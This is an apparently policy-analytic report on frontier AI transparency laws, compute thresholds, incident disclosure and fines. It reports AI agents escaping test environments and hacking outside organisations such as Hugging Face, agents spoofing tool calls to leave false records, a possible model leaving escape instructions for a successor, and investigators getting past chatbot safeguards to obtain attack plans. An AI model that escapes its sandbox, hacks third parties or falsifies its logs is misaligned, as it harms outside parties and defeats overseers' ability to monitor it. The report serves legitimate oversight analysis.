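The terms of access can also limit what evaluators examine. For example, METR and Redwood agreed to leave OpenAI's own response out of their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR publicly lists the investigation as a partnership with OpenAI.

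For its pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. In the public report, METR stated that the companies had not removed any information important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is much better than having to trust the developer, and any evaluator could copy the practice.

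In June 2026, Anthropic proposed similar terms for a law in a policy framework that the Assembly committee quotes. An independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and get reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would then publish a review of the report, including its view on whether the redactions were appropriate and any disagreements with the main claims. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely, even about the developer's conduct during the review.

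This would fill a gap in the Illinois law, because the evaluator would judge the company's reasoning about risk as well as its procedures. Developers might still label too much as confidential. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay that accompanied the proposal and called for mandatory testing before release.

### Researchers who have no invitation

Academics and hobbyists who have no agreement with a developer could produce many useful findings. But to test whether a model's safeguards work, they have to try to get around them, which the developer's terms of use may forbid. The developer could then close their accounts or, in the worst case, sue them.

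A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who test in good faith and follow certain rules, such as telling the company about a flaw before publishing it and leaving other users' data alone. It should protect them from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, since a researcher who has lost access can't finish the work. It need not protect anyone who uses a flaw to cause harm, which addresses the usual worry that criminals would pretend to be researchers. The terms of use are unlikely to deter criminals anyway.

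SB 53 has no such protection. Adding one would be easy, but it would help only with tests of publicly available models. It would not give researchers a version without safeguards or access to models that a company uses only internally.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. This could ease several of the problems above. Embedded evaluators would not have to fit their work into the week before a release. They could watch models doing real work, where evaluation awareness is less of a concern, and talk to the staff who monitor those models. Embedded evaluators with broad access at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 might have asked about its test environment before the agents escaped from it.

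Long contact can also make evaluators less independent. People who share an office with a company's staff, and who need the company's goodwill to stay, may start to see problems as the company does. The terms of their access therefore matter, above all whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission and whether the company can remove them.

The pledges are voluntary, but a company could make its pledge binding in California by writing it into its SB 53 safety framework, at least until it revised the framework.

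## Would the rules still work if AI were built in a different way?

Developers in 2026 build frontier models by training very large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, but they may use other techniques in future. A rule is paradigm-independent if it applies in the same way whatever technique developers use. For example, a speed limit applies equally to petrol and electric cars, but a rule requiring catalytic converters makes no sense for electric cars, which have no exhaust.

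Most transparency duties don't depend on how AI is built, which is part of their appeal. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers are right to start with mandatory disclosure because AI develops too quickly for detailed technical rules to keep up. However, the test for who must obey these duties depends more on how AI is built, because it is based on training compute.

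### What each measure assumes

Whistleblower protection depends very little on how AI is built, because it needs only an employer, an employee who notices a danger and someone to tell. California's version covers some models that the rest of SB 53 does not. The whistleblower section, as LawAI quotes it, defines catastrophic risk by what a frontier developer does with any foundation model, whereas the definition behind the safety frameworks refers only to frontier models. A member of a risk team could therefore be protected if she warned about a small model, provided her employer had also trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

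Incident reporting assumes that people can recognise a harm when it happens. Deaths and property damage look much the same whatever software caused them, but the category for stolen model weights depends more on how AI is built now. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that fails to protect a powerful algorithmic secret. A foreign adversary steals it and uses it to build its own models. No weights would have left the company, so on a plain reading this category would not apply, even if people died as a result.

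Safety frameworks and audits depend on a particular technique only if the developer's promises refer to it. For example, a promise to test whether a system can help someone make a pathogen applies to any kind of system.

Reporting on each model is designed for companies that release separate models on particular dates. But developers also adjust models, combine them and connect them to new tools, and it isn't obvious when the result counts as a new model. If models learn continuously from their users, there may be no release date at which to publish a report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found, and disclose major decisions between reports. California's summaries of internal-use risk are already due every three months, so the loss of release dates would disrupt them less than it would disrupt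 the state's public reports.

Testing for dangerous capabilities relies on those capabilities showing up during the test. That is already less certain with models that can detect when they are being tested, and newer ways of building AI make it less certain still. If a model performs better when it has longer to think, an evaluator who gives it a minute may miss what it could do in a day. Testing one model at a time can also miss risks that arise when models are used together. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such information. Either might seem fairly safe alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's information.

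Legislators could fix most of these problems with modest amendments. The rule that determines which companies are covered is harder to fix, and companies it doesn't cover have none of SB 53's duties.

### Why legislators chose training compute

For several years, AI improved mainly because companies trained larger models on more data. Most of the computing went into pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Researchers found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as compute and data increase. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that this suited governments because they could roughly predict how capable a model would be from the size of its training run, and they only had to watch the few companies that could afford enough chips.

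President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 compute threshold in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models of the time had used about half as much compute or less. The threshold therefore marked the point beyond which models would be unfamiliar, and was not based on evidence that they become dangerous there. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defends a similar threshold for a proposed national register of models. She sets it at the limit of what the government knows, though risk may begin at a different point, and expects it to change.

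Compute is also fairly easy to verify for an inspector with access to the records. But it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. LawAI warns that definitions built on layers of proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose.

### What has loosened the link

In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason about a question before answering it. Such a model often gives better answers when it has more computing power at run time, and that computing does not count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

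Developers taught these models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the good ones. SB 53 counts this training towards the total, as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model more than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in what they can do.

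Total compute is also getting harder to calculate. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute wasted when a training run fails and has to restart. If two states answer differently, the same model could count as a frontier model in one but not the other, even though their statutes set the same threshold.

Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. SB 53 does not expressly add the teacher's compute to the student's. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 removed that provision to match California's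 wording. So a large developer could release a capable distilled model without the transparency report it would have to publish for the teacher.

Developers also keep finding better training methods and cleaner data, which let them reach the same ability with less compute.

### How well has Caputo's argument held up?

Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs. He thought the companies might be running short of good data. Leading models used about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and one estimate put the world's total stock at about 300 trillion. He argued that if pretraining stopped producing better models, laws built around it would become less effective just as new sources of risk appeared.

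He used "pretraining frontier" to mean the most that pretraining alone could achieve, and described two possible futures. In one, the leading companies get stuck at that frontier, demand for chips falls, and many smaller companies catch up and try different approaches, so regulators have far more companies to watch. In the other, the leaders find something else to scale up, such as reasoning at run time, synthetic data or automated research, and their wealth keeps them ahead.

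Caputo's point about the law has held up well. Other leading developers soon copied OpenAI's reasoning method, and training compute became a worse guide to a model's ability. His suggestion that pretraining had reached its limits looks weaker. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations in February 2025, and at that time it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The chip glut hasn't arrived either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity worldwide was doubling every nine months. That figure doesn't separate pretraining from other uses of chips, so it can't show whether pretraining still yields worthwhile gains, but it fits Caputo's second future much better than his first.

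Smaller developers are close behind the leaders. Epoch AI found in the same month that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. A company watching only the leaders would have about half a year's warning before other developers could match them.

### A worked example

A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training corrects the error.

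Suppose two developers each train a model on 15 trillion tokens, one with 1.5 trillion parameters and the other with 400 billion. Pretraining the larger model takes 6 × (1.5 × 10^12) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.35 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold. The smaller model takes 3.6 × 10^25, about a third of the threshold. If reinforcement learning made up a fifth of the smaller model's total compute, the high end of the range that Ball and Ramakrishnan gave in 2025, the total would still be only 4.5 × 10^25.

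Now suppose that training becomes three times as efficient each year, a widely used but very uncertain estimate. The table shows how much compute a developer would then need to match the larger model.

| When the developer trains the model | Compute needed for the same ability | Above 10^26 (US states)? | Above 10^25 (EU)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.35 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| One year later | 4.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
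| Two years later | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Three years later | 5 × 10^24 | No | No |

Even if efficiency only doubled in one year, the developer would then need 6.75 × 10^25 operations, which is still below the American line. A model trained with 10^27 operations starts further above the line and would take longer to fall below it, about two years at the faster rate and a little over three at the slower one.

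The leading companies will probably remain covered by the law, because they will use the savings to train better models and stay above 10^26. But models with the abilities that were at the frontier a year or two earlier will fall below that threshold. On Hadfield's reasoning, that may be acceptable, because the government should have learned about those abilities by then. It is much less acceptable for biological weapons. A model that can help a novice make one is just as dangerous after better models exist, and by then its developer may be a small company that doesn't have to report to the state.

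The fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projects over 200 models above 10^26 by 2030. Maldonado objects that developers of fairly harmless models will then pay for compliance while smaller, risky models stay exempt. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has given a similar warning, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. SB 53's revenue test reduces the compliance costs of covering too many models, since most of the law's duties fall only on large developers, but it doesn't address models below the compute threshold.

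### Which companies are covered?

Outsiders can't reliably do this calculation for most models, because developers rarely publish the numbers. In January 2026, the only companies publicly known to have met SB 53's compute threshold were OpenAI and xAI, according to LawAI, and only OpenAI was known to be a large frontier developer.

Other accounts disagree. Brookings, another think tank, wrote that no existing model met the threshold and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above existing training runs, yet it counted about five to eight companies under the law. The law could cover those companies before any model met the threshold if they had only begun to train such models. But Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of several orders of magnitude.

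Epoch AI's figures are estimates too. When a developer has published the size of its model and dataset, or the chips it used and for how long, Epoch AI calculates compute from that information. Otherwise, it estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests. That method assumes that more capable models still use more compute, so it could overestimate the compute used by an unusually efficient model.

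SB 53 leaves each company to work out its own status under the law. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, tells developers to list their models, add up the compute for each and then check their revenue. Developers don't have to include the result in their transparency reports. Hadfield's register would fill this gap, because every developer above the threshold would confidentially tell the government how much compute and data it had used.

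No official public list of covered companies appears to exist in early December 2026, but companies' behaviour gives some clues. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework follows SB 53's wording closely, which suggests Anthropic thinks the law applies to it or soon will. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but they may have done so as a precaution or because of the EU's rules. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed which companies such policies should cover as one of the choices California has to make.

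The disclosure statements due from January 2027 will give officials in New York and Illinois a list of the companies that consider themselves covered. Officials would still have to find any companies that wrongly decided they weren't covered.

### What could replace the compute threshold?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies rather than starting from their models. Their sample text would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, and he now works at OpenAI. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

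Supporters of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare AI developers to banks. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can quickly make a safe product risky, so American law regulates many banks according to characteristics such as their size. A company that spends billions on AI research will probably still be a major developer next year, whatever technique it adopts. Regulating the company also covers dangers that no single model creates, such as badly guarded research secrets or a saboteur on the staff.

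If a company split its research among subsidiaries to avoid the threshold, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, the attempt would be obvious because so few companies are near the frontier, and courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. They accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to companies spending well below $1 billion, and they don't claim to know what would be. Their sample text also depends partly on how AI is built. It refers to training "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" on large and varied datasets, so a company that built AI in a very different way could argue that its spending didn't count.

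SB 53 already regulates partly at the level of the company. A company comes under the law only if it trains a large model, but duties such as the whistleblower channel then apply to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this kind of mixture as a sensible intermediate step, though they would measure a company's size by research spending, while SB 53 uses revenue. A California State Assembly committee added the revenue test, at first set at $100 million, to avoid burdening small startups. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff, but it measures danger poorly because a well-funded startup may have almost no sales.

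A law could also define frontier models by what they can do. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. This would have solved the efficiency problem in the worked example, because it would still cover the developer who matched the larger model a year later. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

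Rules that depend on a model's abilities are hard to apply because a company usually can't measure those abilities until it has trained the model, and researchers disagree about how to measure them even then. If finding a dangerous ability makes a developer subject to the law, the developer also has a reason not to look for one, which is a serious flaw in a law meant to produce evidence. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this flaw by presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is covered. A developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can designate capable models below that threshold.

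The Commission can also change the threshold as hardware and training methods improve. SB 53 provides only for a yearly reassessment, so only California's Legislature could change the threshold there. An agency could act faster, but LawAI cites a discouraging precedent: American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. Officials defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second and had to keep raising the limit as ordinary computers improved. Eventually that metric became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

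The final version of SB 1047 could have had the same problem, because it would have let a state agency adjust the compute thresholds from 2027 but not replace compute with a better measure. An agency with wider powers would avoid this, though at the federal level it might face more lawsuits. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. LawAI therefore advises Congress to state explicitly that the agency may write and update the definition.

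Every measure has gaps, so it matters how legislators combine them. SB 53 imposes its main duties only on companies that pass both a compute test and a revenue test. A law could instead cover any developer that passes either a compute test or a research-spending test, an option that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention. For example, a company that spent $2 billion on AI research and trained its best model with 5 × 10^25 operations is outside SB 53 today but would be covered by such a law. The law would also cover some companies unnecessarily, but that is easier to justify for a duty to disclose than for a ban or a licence.

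## What have policymakers learned so far?

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues return to the "evidence dilemma" from *The California Report*, in which governments risk acting too early on thin evidence or too late to prevent harm. They value SB 53 largely as a way to ease this dilemma.

The attack on Hugging Face shows both sides of the dilemma. California had no law banning internet access during hacking tests, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company. If the state had passed such a ban in January 2026, OpenAI could have complied fully and the agents would still have got out, while legislators might have considered the problem solved. OpenAI already intended its test to run offline, but the model reportedly escaped through a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to a letter to the Speaker of the House published by the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas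 Democrat.

A disclosure law lets a state act early and collect evidence without choosing a technical fix. A mistake in such a law, such as requiring a useless report that wastes some staff time, should also do less harm than a mistaken technical standard, which may stop companies from adopting a better safeguard.

Legislators still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and the public remains exposed to the risks while they collect it. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, but California's first summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027. By November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues could already cite models that had exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities and broken into outside databases, both of which had been only hypothetical risks before.

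### Where information gets lost

A fact about a model affects a government decision only if someone observes it, records it, discloses it, understands it and acts on it. In 2026, information was lost at each of these five steps.

The people running a test may not notice what the model is doing. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a letter in which ten House members said OpenAI was unaware for roughly a week that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) notes that other House members cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had run some earlier tests with monitoring systems disconnected. Reporting deadlines can't do much about this, because they start only when the company discovers an incident.

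Records of what an AI model did may be wrong even if staff are watching. METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had spoofed some of their tool calls. A tool call is a model's request to run a program or use a service, and a spoofed one leaves a false record of what the model did. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that the investigators found successful spoofing in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though they described it as small-scale.

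A company can also disclose an incident and still withhold most of the details. On 10 August, House Democrats complained to Anthropic that it had "yet to release the relevant logs" from its own incidents, as MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports. The same day, they sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). A completed copy of California's four-item incident form would not have included that information.

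Some disclosure happens in private. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House committee staff a classified briefing on their newest models and what the models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A company can speak more frankly in a classified briefing than on its website, but the staff can't repeat classified details at a public hearing, and outside researchers learn nothing from the briefing.

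Once officials have the facts, they need to make sense of them. The agents OpenAI was testing exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Spending one minute on each would take more than half a year of full-time work. Few state agencies could have matched the two specialist nonprofits that published an analysis five weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents.

Finally, the people who understand the problem may lack the power to act on it. The Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in August were in the minority, so they could ask for answers by 24 August but couldn't compel a response. On 15 September, the ten House members, from both parties, called for urgent legislation, but the House was about to leave for a recess that would last through the midterm elections, and the Speaker started it a day early.

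These losses compound. As a hypothetical example, if 80% of important facts got through each of the five steps, only about a third (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33) would influence a decision. Perfect disclosure would raise that share to only about 41% if the other four steps stayed the same.

### The other incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face got the most attention, but other incidents better show how long disclosure can take. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a third-party test environment, or while interacting with one, and got into another organisation's real systems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the tests date back to April. Meta has also disclosed that its agents left a test environment and hacked outsiders.

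| What happened | How it came out | Delay | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days | Not to Australia, under any of the four regimes |
| Google had an incident in May | Google confirmed it after a press report in September | About four months | Unclear |
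| Claude models broke into three organisations during tests, from April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | Up to four months | Doubtful in California; probably in the EU, if the AI Act covers the models |
| Meta's agents left a test environment and hacked outside systems | Meta disclosed it by mid-September | Unclear | Same doubts as for Anthropic, and Meta has not signed the EU Code |

The fourth column covers reports to an authority. None of the four regimes required a developer to tell the public about any of these incidents.

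The 84 days in the Australian case are nearly six times California's 15-day limit and 28 times the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. The comparison is a little unfair because legal deadlines run from discovery, and the 84 days may include weeks before the developer noticed the incident. Outsiders need the dates of both the incident and its discovery to distinguish slow detection from slow disclosure. California's form asks for the first date but not the second, so OES can't tell from the form alone whether a company met the deadline.

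A prompt report to California might not have helped Australia anyway, because SB 53's rules on sharing incident reports don't mention foreign governments. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want a report when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Most governments outside the EU would currently depend on the developer volunteering the information or an ally passing it on.

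Anthropic and Meta both voluntarily disclosed incidents that they could have tried to keep confidential, but they chose when to do so and how much to say. Google's case is more worrying because confirmation came only after journalists had the story. There may be other incidents that no journalist has heard about, and the known cases give no basis for estimating how many.

Voluntary disclosure can also penalise the companies that speak first. On 10 August, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic and asked the Speaker to schedule open hearings with their chief executives. They didn't write to Google, which had had an incident about three months earlier but hadn't confirmed it. Requiring every developer to report the same kinds of event would reduce the penalty for being honest.

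Somewhat encouragingly, Anthropic announced its three cases nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's announcement may have led Anthropic to check its own tests or made staying silent seem riskier, though the timing alone doesn't prove either.

### What have the agencies received?

California's first annual summaries, from OES on incidents and from the Attorney General on whistleblower reports, are due on 1 January 2027. Until then, the public has little information beyond that from the legislative hearing in August. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect the same day the summaries are due, so neither state will have received reports under its own law by then.

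A legislator who read only the OES summary might wrongly conclude that little happened in 2026. If the agency still considers the Hugging Face attack unreportable, the summary may omit the year's best-known AI incident, and it may omit Anthropic's three breaches for the same reason. OES could reduce this risk by also stating how many reports it received that fell outside the legal definition, if it can do so without identifying the companies.

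In Europe, the Commission has confirmed OpenAI's formal report about the German website, but it may have received others without announcing them.

Governments also withhold information about AI oversight. In August, the White House shared the outline of a voluntary AI security framework with a handful of technology companies, so those companies knew more than the public about how the government planned to check them. More than two dozen advocates then asked the administration to publish how it would review frontier models before wider release, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

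### Do officials have the staff to use it?

The amount of paperwork shouldn't overwhelm California's Office of Emergency Services (OES). If five to eight companies count as large developers, as Brookings estimated, they would send OES between 20 and 32 quarterly summaries of internal-use risk a year. One analyst could read them all, but judging them would be harder. The analyst would need to notice, for example, that a company had tested a model without the tools its staff use with it every day.

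OES has recruited at least one person with relevant expertise, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford. But AI companies hire from the same small group, and a state agency will struggle to compete with them on pay. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped write *Trust but Verify* and helped lead the working group behind *The California Report*, has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the project, is at OpenAI.

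The European AI Office has a bigger job. Its 36-person unit for the most advanced models has to follow incidents until companies resolve them and judge whether each signatory has justified the remaining risk. That is probably enough people to read the documents, but it seems too few if several companies have serious incidents in the same month, as nearly happened in July.

Governments can also collect evidence themselves. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Investigators sought help from two of the systems, chosen at random, with a plot to kill many people with an explosive device, and from the other two with an attack on the electrical grid. All four systems at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards and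 obtained usable information from each system in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. But its investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so the tests don't show how much the models contributed. Anthropic said GAO had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms, and GAO agreed.

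GAO needed no disclosure law to run its covert tests, and it chose the questions itself. But covert testing works only on products that outsiders can use, so it couldn't have revealed what OpenAI's agents were doing inside the company. It was also slow, as GAO released the report on 18 November, about half a year after the tests. GAO sensibly withheld the prompts and methods that got past the safeguards, but this means other researchers can't repeat the work.

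### Did disclosure change policy?

METR and Redwood's review of 26 August provides the clearest link between published evidence and a political response. Twenty days later, the ten House members cited its findings and wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern".

The lawmakers' remedies fit the evidence less well. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that the letter pressed for several existing bills, including the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for reporting on training data and algorithms. A company could publish all of that without disclosing that its agents had escaped from a test. Representative Don Beyer, who led the letter, had already co-written the bill, so the attack probably gave him a new argument for it.

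Other responses came faster. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow, suspend or shut down dangerous models, and would require developers to report serious incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026). The sponsors had probably started writing the bill before the attack became public, since two days is very little time to draft one. Another article on Lieu's website describes lawmakers as "already on edge" about models' hacking abilities.

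On 3 August, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on how its models got around safeguards and why nobody identified the activity sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). They would have had little reason to ask if OpenAI had not announced the incident.

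House Democratic committee leaders have also asked five frontier developers to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The request appears to cover more than California's SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A misalignment incident, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, need not hurt anyone. But a company can legally refuse the request, and the 48 hours begin only when it detects the incident. If they had begun on 20 July, OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face would have met the deadline.

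Democrats will have more leverage from January 2027, when they take control of both chambers of Congress and gain subpoena power. They plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan is also reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not backed the changes, although he had signed the September letter calling for stronger oversight.

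It is hard to say how much of this the disclosures caused. In an exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Some were presumably reacting to news of escaped agents and others to a data centre near their home, and a politician can respond to both groups with the same bill. SB 53's role is even harder to establish, because these responses followed public announcements, press reports and outside research. The public may never find out whether a confidential filing in California led an official to act in 2026.

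President Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. FedScoop reports that in September he called fears about AI a "hoax" and argued that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that restrictions could benefit China. In the evidence dilemma, missing evidence is the main obstacle to good policy, but someone who worries most about losing to China could accept every finding about the Hugging Face attack and still oppose new rules.

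## What happens to a developer that breaks the rules?

State attorneys general and the European Commission can already act against developers that break the rules. The fines in the American laws are small relative to the size of these developers, and none was publicly known to have paid one by early December 2026. California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, but under general laws that long predate SB 53.

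### How large are the fines?

The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $40 billion. At that rate the company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The table shows how long it would take to bring in the amount of each maximum fine.

| Regime | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
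| California | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 13 or 39 minutes |
| Illinois | Attorney General and state emergency management agency | $3 million for a repeat violation | 39 minutes |
| EU | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |

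The EU figure is a little high, because the Commission uses turnover from the previous financial year and OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly. Even so, the European maximum rises with a company's turnover, while the American maximums are fixed. For a developer that only just counts as large, with $500 million in revenue, California's maximum fine equals about 17.5 hours of revenue. As a share of revenue, that is 80 times what the same fine would be for OpenAI.

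The California Legislature cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million when it amended the bill in 2025. Only large developers can be fined, so a smaller frontier developer faces no fine for failing to publish a transparency report or report an incident.

A developer can be fined for more than one violation, for example if it skips a promised test and then misreports it. But SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations that continue for months or affect several models, and there would have to be a very large number of them for the total fine to matter. Twenty violations, each fined at the maximum, would cost OpenAI less than four and a half hours of revenue. California would need to prove about 1,200 such violations to match the maximum European fine.

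A company may also gain more from breaking a rule than the maximum fine of $1 million. Suppose that skipping a test lets OpenAI release a model a week earlier, and the model adds 1% to its revenue. OpenAI would earn about $7.7 million extra that week.

Defenders of the law can reply that fines aren't the main deterrent. A judge can order a company to change how it works. Once a lawsuit begins, the state can use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Executives may fear discovery more than a fine, since internal messages can embarrass a company and lead to other lawsuits. Damage to a company's reputation is a less certain deterrent. Business customers and investors can take their money elsewhere, but Anthropic suffered few visible consequences when it dropped its pledge to pause.

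### When is a safety statement illegal?

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban also covers statements about compliance with a safety framework. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

The exception applies only if a statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a company announces that its monitoring would catch any agent that got out of a test, and the monitoring later fails. If engineers had tested the system carefully and found no flaw, the exception should protect the company. If executives sincerely believed the claim but nobody had tested the system, the statement was made in good faith, but it would be hard to call it reasonable.

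The exception covers only statements. It doesn't excuse a developer that breaks its framework through an honest misreading, though a court could set a lower fine because the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early accusation under SB 53 involved this kind of disputed reading. In February 2026, about five weeks after the Act took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before release, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes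 watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI answered that the framework requires the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in the model, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, and was confident it had complied with SB 53. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex.

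That answer depends on the model's long-range autonomy, which OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive way to assess, so it relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading of its framework may be right, but the safety report was an awkward place to present it. SB 53 already has a procedure for revising a framework. If a developer can instead use the report on a single model to settle what an unclear sentence in its framework means, it can choose the meaning just when one meaning would delay a release. Courts often read unclear contracts against whoever wrote them, and a judge might treat a safety framework the same way, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

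The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public finding against OpenAI appears to have followed.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

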